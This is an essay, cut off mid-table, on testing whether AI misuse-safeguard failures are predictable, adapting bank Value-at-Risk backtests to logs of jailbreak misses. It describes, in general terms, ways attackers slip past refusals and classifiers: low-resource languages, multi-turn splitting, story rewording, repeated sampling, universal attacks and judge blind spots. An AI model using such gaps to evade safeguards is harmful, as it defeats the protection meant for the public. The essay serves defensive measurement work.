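# Are failures of AI safeguards predictable from information available in advance?

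## What it means for a safeguard failure to be predictable

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines safeguards against misuse as technical measures that developers adopt to keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. For example, a safeguard may be meant to stop a model from giving instructions for making a weapon. Safeguards sometimes fail, and a developer who states how often they will fail is making a forecast. Whether the failures were predictable then depends on how good that forecast was. Banks have faced the same question about their forecasts of trading losses since the 1990s.

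Developers commonly combine two kinds of safeguard. The first is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Human evaluators rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they rate well, including such refusals. Developers also invent their own attacks and train the model to resist them. The second is a screening classifier, a separate program that reads the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and blocks the exchange if it looks harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as successive layers, so that one may still block a request that gets past the other.

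A classifier gives each exchange a score and acts when the score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A classifier that uses little compute reads every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic in one version, to a slower and more accurate classifier. Only the second classifier can refuse. According to *Exstill* (2026), Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also described how they screen the traffic to their products.

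Either kind of safeguard can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful attempt through (a miss). *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that trained refusal can turn away people defending their own networks and still accept a malicious request whose purpose the user has disguised. With a classifier, the tradeoff is explicit because lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives.

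False positives are easier to count than misses. Cunningham's team ran their newest system on real traffic and found that it flagged 0.05% of it, against 0.38% for an earlier generation. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so the figure is a fair estimate of the false positive rate, but it doesn't measure misses. To find those, the team paid people to attack the systems, and found 13 serious breaks in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against a successor. These figures are not miss rates either, because a break counted only if one method of attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. A miss on just one question was not counted.

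### What banks ask of a loss forecast

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a forecast of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability. In the standard example, given in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005), a bank that reports a one-day 1% VaR of $10 million should expect to lose more than $10 million on 1% of days. A day when the loss exceeds the forecast is called a violation.

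Because the bank issues a new forecast every day, it is reasonable to demand that violations be unforeseeable. Suppose the risk manager sees in the morning that markets are in turmoil. The chance of losing more than $10 million is now well above 1%, so the manager should report a larger number for today. If the manager does this with every piece of useful information, violations will still occur on 1% of days, but every day will look equally likely to have one beforehand. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009) give the practical rule in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* that anything that helps to forecast a violation should be used to improve the VaR. The framework behind this rule comes from Christoffersen (1998), *Evaluating interval forecasts*.

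Real forecasts fall short of this. In the market crash of early 2020, many banks had violations at the same time, which would have raised their capital requirements by $3.3 billion. Regulators disregarded those violations because they may have reflected unusual markets rather than bad models (Federal Reserve, 2021). *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (Lynch, Hasan and Siddique, 2023) gives some reason to doubt that explanation. It reports that violations in the previous ten business days helped to forecast further ones, as did the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the US stock market, and that past violations became more informative during the crisis. The first violation of March 2020 may therefore have been bad luck, but the later ones were partly foreseeable.

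### The same demand on a safeguard

Number the harmful attempts on a system in order. Write I_t = 1 if the safeguard lets attempt t through and I_t = 0 if it stops it. The resulting row of ones and zeros is the hit sequence. Let p be the promised rate, meaning the miss probability that the developer states before anybody knows the outcome, and let the information set be everything the defender knows at that point. The promise holds if, for every attempt,

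E[I_t | information set] = p.

Since I_t can only be 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of a miss. The equation therefore requires that this probability stay at p given any information available to the defender in advance. This requirement is called conditional coverage. Unconditional coverage is weaker and requires only that the overall share of misses equal p. Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage, because a probability that is p in every circumstance is also p on average. The reverse is not true, as two invented records of twenty attempts show.

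Scattered: 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0

In a run: 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0

Both contain four misses, a rate of 20%, and if the developer promised 20% both have the right average. In the scattered record a miss follows a miss one time in four, and follows a stopped attempt three times in fifteen. Those shares, 25% and 20%, are close, so knowing the last outcome is of little use. In the other record a miss follows a miss three times in four and follows a stopped attempt once in fifteen. A defender who has just seen a miss there should expect another, whatever the developer promised. (Perfectly even spacing would be no better. If every fifth attempt got through, anybody could count to five.)

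Bank regulators' rule counts violations over 250 trading days, regardless of their timing, and a bank's capital multiplier starts to rise only with the fifth. Campbell points out that four violations in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread evenly, yet only the eight would raise the multiplier.

Published figures on AI safeguards leave the same ambiguity. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers given ten attempts get past safeguards about half the time. This would happen if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 6.7%, and one safeguard failure would then not help predict the next. The same result would occur if half the targets failed every time and the other half never did. Half of all single attempts would then succeed, and the result of one attempt on a target would be enough to predict the other nine.

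### What the defender can know beforehand

Advance information about a safeguard comes in three kinds: features of the prompt, the time, and earlier misses. One feature of the prompt is its language. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were scarce in their training data. Time matters because attackers keep finding new methods and developers then train against them, so misses should rise after a discovery and fall after a repair. Earlier misses matter because people reuse what works. Cunningham and colleagues worry most about "universal" attacks, which get past a safeguard on most of the questions in a subject, so that one miss predicts others almost by definition.

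Whether a failure is predictable depends on what information is available to the person predicting it. *CAViaR* (Engle and Manganelli, 1999) illustrates this with an absurd value-at-risk model that picks its figure at random each day, reporting an enormous one on most days and a very low one on the rest. Losses then exceed the figure at the right rate and in no pattern, but anyone who has seen the day's figure knows whether that day's loss will exceed it. Similarly, if a safeguard switched itself off for a random 2% of attempts, the record of past failures would show no pattern, but anyone who could see the switch would know when the safeguard was going to miss.

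*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) provides a less artificial case. It compares three value-at-risk (VaR) models on US stock index futures from 2008 to 2022. The model with the worst overall accuracy, which based its forecasts only on the last 250 trading days, was the only one to pass the paper's calibration test. The test checked only whether each forecast was right given the forecast itself, so a model could pass while ignoring information available to a better-informed observer.

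### Forecasting a rate, ranking prompts, foreseeing a miss

People who call safeguard failures predictable may mean that the overall failure rate can be forecast, that risky prompts can be ranked, or that a particular miss can be foreseen. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. Suppose a safeguard faces 10,000 harmful attempts and misses 100 of them, a rate of 1%. Of these attempts, 2,000 are in a language scarce in the training data and account for 80 of the misses, while the other 8,000 account for 20.

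Forecasting the overall rate is the least demanding kind of prediction. If each of 10,000 attempts had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the number of misses would fall between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time, even if no one could tell in advance which attempts would succeed. The forecast does depend on future attempts resembling past ones. This assumption is usually stated as exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new cases wouldn't change their joint probability, as with cards from a well-shuffled pack. In the records of twenty attempts above, exchangeability would make all 4,845 arrangements of four misses equally likely. The four misses are consecutive in only 17 of them, so a run like that one is a reason to doubt the assumption. Conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds with a guaranteed bound on errors, also depends on exchangeability.

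The assumption that prompts in use will resemble those used for testing fails easily. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, based on a curated collection of instructions. The detector flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users. These errors were false positives, but a forecast of how many harmful prompts a detector will miss depends on the same assumption.

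Ranking means putting the attempts more likely to succeed above the rest. The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random stopped one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the invented example, scoring attempts only by whether the prompt is in the scarce language gives an AUROC of about 0.80.

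A score that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones can still misrank which harmful prompts will succeed. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a score that separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.936, or 0.803 after rewording meant to get past refusals. Of the 100 reworded harmful prompts, 27 drew a harmful answer from a small open model. The same score distinguished these from the other 73 with an AUROC of only 0.220, far worse than guessing, because it tended to rank successful attacks below failed ones. The successes were therefore fairly predictable, since anyone who already knew that the prompts were harmful could have reversed the ranking and reached 0.78. The study covers few prompts and counts harmful answers, not everything that a classifier would let through, but the reversal also appeared with other models and other attacks.

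The number of attacks a safeguard stops depends on its threshold as well as on how well it ranks attacks above harmless inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues found that some detectors with a high AUROC caught few attacks of a given family once the threshold was strict enough to avoid flagging harmless users.

Predicting a particular miss is much harder. In the invented example, the scarce language is a strong warning sign, yet the safeguard still stops 96% of the 2,000 attempts in it, so someone who predicted a miss every time would be wrong 1,920 times. Predicting a single miss with confidence requires the probability of a miss to be near one, as when an attacker repeats a method that worked a minute ago and nobody has fixed the fault.

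Conditional coverage is a stricter standard than this suggests, because a safeguard can violate it even when nobody can predict the next miss. For example, if a developer promises that the probability of a miss is 1% for all groups, a safeguard violates the standard when that probability is 4% for one recognisable group and 0.25% for another.

### Why a predictable miss is useful to the defender

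Such a gap makes the stated rate less reliable, because the rate depends on the mix of attempts. The 1% in the example holds only while a fifth of harmful attempts are in the scarce language. If attackers notice the weakness and all switch to that language, the miss rate rises to 4% even though the safeguard has not changed. Attackers study safeguards to find such weaknesses, whereas markets generally do not study a bank's VaR to find its weak days.

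But the developer can also use the gap to reduce misses. It could set a stricter threshold for the scarce language, send all prompts in that language to the slower classifier, or train the model on more of them. If that stopped every miss in the group, the total would fall from 100 to 20. The burden would fall on harmless users who write in that language, because the developer usually cannot tell at the time which prompts are harmful, only which would be more likely to get through if they were. If the developer could not have predicted any of the 100 misses from the information it had, it could only have tightened the safeguard for everyone or looked for new information.

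When a bank can predict that a loss will exceed its value at risk (VaR), it reports a larger VaR, which corrects the forecast but doesn't prevent the loss. Similarly, a developer could publish two rates, 4% for the scarce language and 0.25% for the rest. This would make the developer's promise accurate without stopping any attacks.

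## Building a record of misses that can be tested

A bank can easily build its hit sequence by comparing each day's loss with that morning's forecast. A developer who wants the same record for a safeguard must decide what counts as one attempt and then find out which attempts got through, often when nobody noticed at the time. Careless choices in this process can add a false pattern to the record or remove a real one.

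### What counts as an attempt

The simplest entry records one request and what the safeguard did with it. Repeats of a prompt get separate entries because language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt may be sent many times before it draws a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports prompts that did so only after 10,000 or more samples. If the developer gave such a prompt a single entry, whether that entry showed a miss would depend mostly on how many times somebody had tried the prompt.

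Sometimes it is better to count misses by conversation than by request. An attacker can spread a harmful request over several turns that look innocent one by one, so *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers build filters that take account of the conversation's history. But a long conversation gives the safeguard more chances to fail, so a miss rate promised per request is of little use for predicting the rate per conversation. Counting by account shows how many attackers ever succeed, but it doesn't distinguish an account that got through on its second try from one that needed two hundred. A developer who logs each request with its conversation and account can work out the other two counts later.

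The denominator of the miss rate should include only harmful attempts. If a system handles a million exchanges, 1,000 of them are harmful attempts, and 50 of those get through, the miss rate is 5%. Dividing by all traffic gives 0.005%, which would fall if more harmless users signed up.

Somebody then has to decide which attempts are harmful, and published test sets are a poor guide. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ten "harmful" prompts about political activities in a widely used set. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one prompt and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. Answering a permitted question doesn't count as a miss. It helps if the people who classify the requests don't see the answers, since a shocking answer can make an ordinary request look worse.

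Whether an attempt "gets through" depends on which safeguard is being tested. A screening classifier misses an attempt when it passes the request, even if the model behind it then refuses. For the whole system, the natural criterion is a harmful answer. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, addresses the request and would help achieve the request's goal. The two criteria give different hit sequences from the same traffic.

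### What to fix and log before the outcome

A testable promise needs a number and a description of the attempts and the period it covers. Developers publish figures that look like promises but are results of past tests. Anthropic reported that a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons detected 94.8% of them in a preliminary test on synthetic data, which implies a miss rate of 5.2%, but nobody committed to that rate for real exchanges. OpenAI warns that its scores on one set of deliberately difficult voice prompts do not indicate performance across production traffic.

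A developer also has to promise a miss rate before counting the misses. If it counts first and then promises the rate it observed, it will always have kept the promise. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) makes this point about social media platforms that remove posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, along with the method of calculation, but does not require them to declare a target in advance. A platform may even define accuracy as the share of decisions that survived a complaint, so complaints can never contradict the published figure.

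The log should list entries in the order in which the attempts happened, because misses often come to light weeks later. If a reviewer clears a backlog on a Friday and finds six misses from six different weeks, filing them all under Friday creates a run of misses that never occurred. Agarwal and colleagues apply the same rule to moderation by counting a reversal in the period when the platform made the original decision, whenever the reversal arrives. The log should also record when each miss was discovered, to show what the defender knew at the time. If nobody found Monday's miss until Friday, the defender didn't know about it on Wednesday, so it can't help to show that the defender could have foreseen Wednesday's miss.

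*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working log of roughly this kind at Pinterest, where a model screens images for low quality. For each item, the system stores the model version, the score, the threshold, the time and the route the item took. It also stores where the final label came from and how likely the item was to be audited. A log for a safeguard would also include the language of the prompt and any other features that seem worth testing. The developer should define these features before looking at the misses, because anyone who searches 30 misses for a shared feature will find one, even if it is there by chance.

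The log should also show whether the safeguard ran, with a separate code for cases where a monitor returned no valid score. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A record of only the classifiers' decisions would have omitted those exchanges.

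### Misses that nobody reviews

Misses are hard to find in the two places review teams usually look, blocked requests and user reports. Blocked requests contain none, and a person who wanted a harmful answer and got one has no reason to report it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give this lack of motive to report as one reason user reports understate violations at Pinterest, where confirmed reports correlated only weakly with the measured share of views that went to forbidden content.

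Medicine has long had this problem. Doctors often give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, so they never learn how many of the others had the disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the medical analysis of this "verification bias" to Begg and Greenes in 1983 and its counterpart in machine learning, "selective labels", to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Checking the flagged cases more carefully doesn't reveal the missed ones. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a language model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not. Its "remote" labels were almost always right, but it missed many remote jobs, which a check of those labels alone would not have shown.

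Reports still provide a lower bound on the miss rate. If a safeguard blocked 980 requests and reviewers have confirmed 40 misses, then at least 3.9% of harmful attempts (40 of 1,020) got through, however few people report misses. If some of the 980 were harmless, the true rate is higher. Agarwal and colleagues derive such bounds, allowing for reports that reviewers confirmed by mistake. Such a count can refute a promised miss rate of at most 2% but can't confirm it, because any number of further misses may have gone unreported.

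To get an estimate, the developer has to draw a random sample of the traffic that the safeguard allowed and have somebody read it. Rare failures are hard to find this way. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) calculates that a failure must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. OpenAI, where Sheahan and Carroll work, estimates its models' failure rates from some 200,000 production conversations per model. Outsiders don't have that access, so Sheahan and Carroll tried a public collection of chats as a substitute. They predicted the production rates to within a factor of about three on average, which is good for a first look but would not distinguish a safeguard that misses 2% from one that misses 5%.

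Auditors can learn more from a sample of a given size by reading more of the suspicious traffic and then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose a safeguard allowed a million exchanges, of which 10,000 scored just below the blocking threshold. Auditors read half of those 10,000 and one in a hundred of the other 990,000, about 14,900 exchanges in all. They find 30 misses in the first group and 2 in the second. Each miss in the first group counts as two because auditors read half of that group, and each miss in the second counts as a hundred because they read one in a hundred. The estimate is 30 × 2 + 2 × 100 = 260 misses. If the safeguard also stopped 12,740 harmful attempts, the estimated miss rate is 260 out of 13,000, or 2%. Without the weights, it would have been 32 out of 12,772, or 0.25%.

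Gao and colleagues calculate their miss rate the same way, by inverse probability weighting, which is why their log stores each item's audit probability. The method works only if every exchange had some chance of selection, which Dobi and colleagues guarantee by adding a small constant to the risk score that guides their sampling. The resulting estimate is noisy. In the example, 200 of the 260 estimated misses come from two low-scoring exchanges, the kind of miss the classifier was most wrong about. If the auditors had found only one of them, the estimate would have been 1.2%.

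Weighting corrects the estimated miss rate but does not show whether misses come in runs. If auditors read 1% of exchanges, each chosen independently, the chance that they read both of two consecutive misses is 1 in 10,000, so misses that come in runs will look scattered. A developer who wants to know whether one miss predicts another would do better to pick accounts or periods of time at random and have auditors read every exchange in them.

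### When the grader is wrong

Reading thousands of answers is slow and unpleasant, so most developers and researchers leave the grading to an automated judge, either a classifier trained for the purpose or an ordinary chat model instructed to grade. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 answers. The trained classifier recognised 97.4% of the harmful answers (its recall), and 83.5% of its "harmful" verdicts were right (its precision). The three chat models had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall was 6%, 17% and 65%. These were small open models with untuned instructions, so larger models with tuned instructions may well do better. The classifier also had the advantage of a dataset built to validate it.

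The damage such errors do depends on how rare misses are. If 10,000 harmful attempts have a true miss rate of 2%, there are 200 real misses and 9,800 stopped attempts. A judge with a recall of 65% finds 130 of the real misses. If it also wrongly marks 1% of the stopped attempts as misses, it adds 98 false ones. The record then contains 228 misses, an apparent rate of 2.28%. This is close to the true rate only because the 98 false misses nearly offset the 70 real ones that the judge didn't find, and 43% of the recorded misses are false.

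A false alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic. About 45% of the answers in Gao's set were harmful. Going by the published figures, the chat model with 65% recall raised false alarms on roughly 13% of the rest, and the trained classifier on 16%. At 16%, a safeguard with a true miss rate of 2% would appear to miss more than 17%, and about nine in ten of the recorded misses would be false. Real traffic is probably easier to judge, since plain refusals are hard to mistake for anything else. But precision measured where nearly half the answers are harmful doesn't apply to a log where one in fifty is. Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works only if the precision comes from data with a similar share of harmful answers, and, as Gao notes, it doesn't correct for low recall.

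With both error rates in hand, the developer can undo their average effect. Write r for the judge's recall and f for its false alarm rate. The apparent rate is r × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate), and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate − f) / (r − f).

In the example this is (0.0228 − 0.01) / (0.65 − 0.01) = 0.02. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. To use it, the developer needs to estimate r and f from a sample graded by people. When misses are rare, the estimate of f matters most. If the judge's false alarm rate were 0.5% but the developer believed it was 1%, the corrected rate would be 1.2% instead of the true 2%.

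*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. With a recall of 0.06 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, the correction divides by 0.05, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the apparent rate becomes an error of two points. The formula also has no usable input when the judge reports no failures at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) encountered this case with agents that carry out transactions for customers, and concluded that a rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people check independently. It also warns against mixing units, such as using recall per type of failure to correct a rate per turn of conversation.

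The correction also assumes that the judge errs equally often on every kind of attempt. Timm and colleagues compared their grader with people on 600 answers and found that it overlooked 33% of successful attacks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. Leaving aside false alarms, a safeguard that missed 2% of attempts in both subjects would appear to miss 1.3% in biology and 1.8% in cybersecurity. Anyone testing whether the subject predicts a miss would find a difference caused by the grader.

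Style has a similar effect. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) rewrote answers as stories, which hardly changed what people thought of them, but the share of harmful answers that one judge passed as safe rose by 24 percentage points. Such errors can hide a real weakness or suggest one that doesn't exist. Suppose 4% of attempts that ask for a story produce a harmful answer, compared with 2% of other attempts, and the judge recognises 40% of harmful stories and 80% of other harmful answers. It would then record a success rate of 1.6% for both kinds of attempt. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), however, put fixed text around 600 unchanged replies and found that the verdicts of most of the eight judges tested barely changed, while a few judges had particular blind spots. For one of those few, an instruction to ignore tone cut the effect about tenfold.

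The wording of a judge's prompt can also distort the log. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the prompt without changing what it asked for moved the rate of responses judged harmful by up to 20.1 percentage points. If a developer rewords the prompt halfway through a log, the safeguard will seem to have changed. The log should therefore record the judge's version as well as the safeguard's. A small set of human grades in every important category is also more useful than a large overall set.

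### Why published success rates do not add up to a record

The hundreds of attack success rates in the literature can't replace such a record, because they depend on how many tries each study allowed. Chouldechova and colleagues note that these rates usually give the share of goals that an attacker reached within those tries. In one comparison they examined, researchers reported 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for a rival. The first figure came from generating 392 answers to each prompt and grading the most promising, the second from grading a single answer. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated unaltered prompts 50 times on an older model, they reached 0.83, close to the 0.88 that another study had reported for the best of 17 attack methods, though with a different judge.

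Sampling many answers also multiplies grading errors. A judge with a 1% false alarm rate that grades 100 harmless answers to the same prompt has a 63% chance of wrongly recording at least one successful attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that such mistakes inflate the measured success of attacks that rely on many samples. Its 6,642 human labels cover only answers that an automated judge had classified as harmful, so they can reveal false alarms but not harmful answers that the judge missed.

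Some studies count universal attacks instead of single attempts. Timm and colleagues called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the prompts in a subject. In July 2026 they found 63 universal attacks among 1,000 randomly assembled ones on Grok 4.5, and none on Claude Fable 5. They stopped testing an attack in a subject if it worked on only three of the first eight prompts, so some individual attempts may still have succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

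Even two studies with the same unit may differ in their judges. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that grades 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge undercounts failures in one system and overcounts them in the other, the first appears to fail 46% of the time and the second 60%. Joining such studies end to end would be worse than averaging them. If one has a failure rate of 1% and the next 5%, the combined sequence has few failures in the first part and more in the second, and a test for clustering will detect the boundary between the studies. Records of single attempts would let a reader resolve most of these problems, but few studies keep them in enough detail, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments.

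### A log of 1,000 attempts

Suppose a developer promises, before the first attempt arrives, that a safeguard will let through 2% of harmful attempts (p = 0.02). The developer then logs 1,000 harmful attempts in order, one entry per request, recording the prompt's features, the time and the account before anyone knows the result. At the promised rate, about 20 would be misses. The log contains 28, a rate of 2.8%.

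If the judge from the earlier example, with its recall of 65% and false alarm rate of 1%, had graded these attempts, the corrected miss rate would be (0.028 − 0.01) / 0.64, or about 2.8%, the same as the recorded rate. But only about 18 of the 28 recorded misses would be real, and the judge would have recorded about 10 other real misses as zeros. Those errors would ruin any attempt to learn where the misses fall. This example therefore assumes that people read all 1,000 outcomes and that the 28 misses are real.

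## Testing how many misses occur and in what order

A safeguard with a true miss rate of 2% will seldom miss exactly 20 of 1,000 harmful attempts, so the 28 misses in the log may be due to chance. Kupiec's 1995 test, the standard one for this question, compares how probable the log would be at the promised rate with how probable it would be at the rate that fits it best. Christoffersen's 1998 tests make the same kind of comparison for the order of the misses.

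### The count

Suppose every attempt has the same chance q of getting through, whatever happened before it. The probability of one particular record, with x misses in n attempts, is then a product of n factors, one q for each miss and one 1 − q for each stopped attempt:

L(q) = q^x × (1 − q)^(n − x).

This function is the likelihood of q. The derivative of its logarithm is x/q − (n − x)/(1 − q), which is zero at q = x/n, so the observed rate is the one that makes the record most probable. Kupiec's statistic sets the promised rate p against it:

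LR_count = −2 ln[L(p) / L(x/n)].

The statistic is zero when the observed rate equals p and grows as the observed rate moves away from p. If the promise holds and the record is long, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. A developer who tests at the 5% level therefore rejects the promise when the statistic exceeds 3.84.

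For the log, the statistic is

2 × [28 ln(0.028/0.02) + 972 ln(0.972/0.98)] = 2 × (9.421 − 7.967) = 2.91.

The record is 4.3 times as probable at a miss rate of 2.8% as at the promised 2%, but the test doesn't reject the promise, because it accepts any count from 12 to 29. Passing is weak support for the promise, since the same 28 misses would also have passed if the developer had promised any rate from 1.9% to 3.9%.

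Kupiec's test rejects a forecast for too few misses as well as for too many. One of the four trading desks that Berkowitz and colleagues studied failed because its VaR forecasts were too conservative, with one violation in 623 days when about six were expected. Someone concerned only with excess misses can use a one-sided test, such as the one that Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2014) propose in *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests*. If the true rate is 2%, an exact calculation gives a 5.07% chance of 28 or more misses in 1,000 attempts, so the log just passes at the 5% level, though it would have failed with 29 misses.

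### The order

Christoffersen's independence test lets the chance of a miss depend on the previous outcome. The chance of a miss is π01 after a stopped attempt and π11 after a miss. The 1,000 attempts in the log form 999 consecutive pairs, and 7 of the 28 misses were immediately followed by another miss.

| Previous attempt | Next attempt stopped | Next attempt missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
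| Stopped | n00 = 950 | n01 = 21 | 2.2% |
| Missed | n10 = 21 | n11 = 7 | 25% |

Taking the first attempt as given, the likelihood is again a product with one factor for each pair:

L(π01, π11) = (1 − π01)^n00 × π01^n01 × (1 − π11)^n10 × π11^n11.

It is largest at the observed shares, 21/971 and 7/28. If the previous outcome makes no difference, the two chances must be equal, and the best single value is 28/999. The independence statistic is minus twice the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood with one common value and the likelihood with two separate ones. The log-likelihoods are −127.691 and −117.027, so

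LR_independence = 2 × (127.691 − 117.027) = 21.33.

The critical value is again 3.84 because the restriction removes one free number. The log fails the test by a wide margin, since it is about 43,000 times as probable with two separate chances as with one.

The joint test asks for both things at once, that π01 and π11 be equal and that their common value be the promised 2%. At 2% the log-likelihood is −129.153, which gives

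LR_joint = 2 × (129.153 − 117.027) = 24.25.

The joint statistic is 24.25, above the critical value of 5.99 for two restrictions, so the joint test also rejects the promise. Pajhede (2015) points out in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* that the joint statistic is the sum of the other two, which shows how much each contributes to a rejection. (The sum is exact when all three use the same 999 pairs, which moves the count statistic from 2.91 to 2.92.) Here, nearly all of the total comes from the order of the misses. The safeguard may well miss 2% of attempts on average, but a defender who had just seen a miss should have put the chance of another at about one in four.

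The joint test can also pass a record that fails the independence test, such as one with a count statistic of 0 and an independence statistic of 5. Running the count and independence tests separately avoids this but gives a good safeguard nearly a 10% chance of failing at least one. The developer should therefore choose the tests before seeing the log.

The conclusion about the running log doesn't depend on the chi-squared approximation. If 28 misses fell at random among 1,000 places, the average number of adjacent pairs would be 28 × 27 / 1,000, or 0.76. The chance of seven or more pairs would be about four in a million.

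### Patterns that neighbours do not show

A test that compares each attempt only with the one before it is easy to evade, even by accident. A different log could also have 28 misses in 1,000 attempts, but in 14 pairs, with one stopped attempt between the two misses in each pair. This could happen if an attacker with a working method alternated with someone whose method failed. No miss directly follows another, so the independence statistic is only 1.6. A busy system handles many users at once, so an attacker's successive attempts will rarely be next to each other in the log.

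Pajhede's test looks back k attempts instead of one. It sorts attempts by whether at least one of the previous k was a miss, then compares the two groups' miss rates with the same likelihood ratio as before. In the log of 14 pairs, with k = 2, the miss rate is 25% when at least one of the previous two attempts was a miss and 1.5% otherwise, and the statistic rises from 1.6 to 46.7. Pajhede suggests k = 5, 10 or 20, which for a bank means a week, two weeks or a month of trading. Safeguards have no such natural unit, and the right k depends on how much other traffic separates an attacker's attempts. The test fails to detect the pattern if k is too small, and if k is too large, many ordinary attempts are grouped with those that follow a miss, which dilutes the difference.

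The Ljung–Box test, which Berkowitz and colleagues recommend applying to hit sequences, measures each delay separately. For each lag k it computes r_k, the correlation between the entries of the record and the entries k places earlier, and combines the first m of them:

LB(m) = n(n + 2) × [r_1²/(n − 1) + r_2²/(n − 2) + … + r_m²/(n − m)].

One of their trading desks shows how testing more lags can change the result. It had four violations in 623 days, and neither Kupiec's test nor Christoffersen's joint test detected a problem (p-values of 0.33 and 0.37). The Ljung–Box test with five lags gave a p-value of 0.009. This is suggestive, but four violations are very few, and the test was one of eleven on the same desk.

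Other tests use the gaps between misses. If every attempt has a 2% chance of getting through, the chance that the next miss comes exactly d attempts after the last one is 0.98^(d − 1) × 0.02, and the average gap is 50 attempts. The chance that the next attempt is a miss (the hazard) stays at 2% however long it has been since the last miss. When misses cluster, the hazard is high just after a miss and then falls, so the record has more short gaps and more very long ones than a constant hazard would produce. Christoffersen and Pelletier proposed a test in 2004 that fits a Weibull distribution, which allows the hazard to rise or fall, and checks whether a constant hazard fits about as well. The test counts the stretches before the first miss and after the last one as gaps of at least their observed length.

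Ziggel and colleagues use a simpler statistic, the sum of the squares of all the gaps, including those before the first miss and after the last. The sum is smallest when misses are evenly spaced and grows when they bunch, because bunching leaves long gaps whose squares are large. In the two records of twenty attempts from the first section, the sum is 114 for the scattered misses and 160 for the run of four. Perfectly even spacing would give 80.

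Yet a sum of 160 is not surprising, because about 13% of the ways to arrange four misses among twenty attempts give a sum at least as large, even though very few put all four misses in a row. Counting neighbours is the better test for a tight run in a short record, while the sum of squares is better when the misses are loosely bunched over a long stretch.

Misses can bunch loosely even when no miss influences the next. Suppose the miss rate is 1% in the first half of a log and 3% in the second. A miss then follows a miss 2.5% of the time and follows a stopped attempt 2.0% of the time, a difference the first-order test is very unlikely to detect. Ziggel and colleagues simulated a stronger version, with violation rates of 0%, 1.5%, 0.5% and 2% in successive quarters of the record. With 2,500 observations, Christoffersen's independence test rejected 10% of such records and the squared-gaps test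 rejected 93%. With 1,000 observations, the figures were 9% and 23%. But when the bunching was short-lived, with risk falling halfway back to normal within five days, the first-order test did slightly better than the squared-gaps test. A developer who doesn't know which pattern to expect has reason to use one test of each kind.

### How much data the tests need

A test's power is the chance that it rejects a promised rate that is false. Power is often low for rare events. Ziggel and colleagues simulated records in which the true rate was 1.5 times the promised rate and tested them at the 5% level. The table shows the share of records that failed the test.

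| Observations | Promise 1%, Kupiec | Promise 1%, one-sided | Promise 5%, Kupiec | Promise 5%, one-sided |
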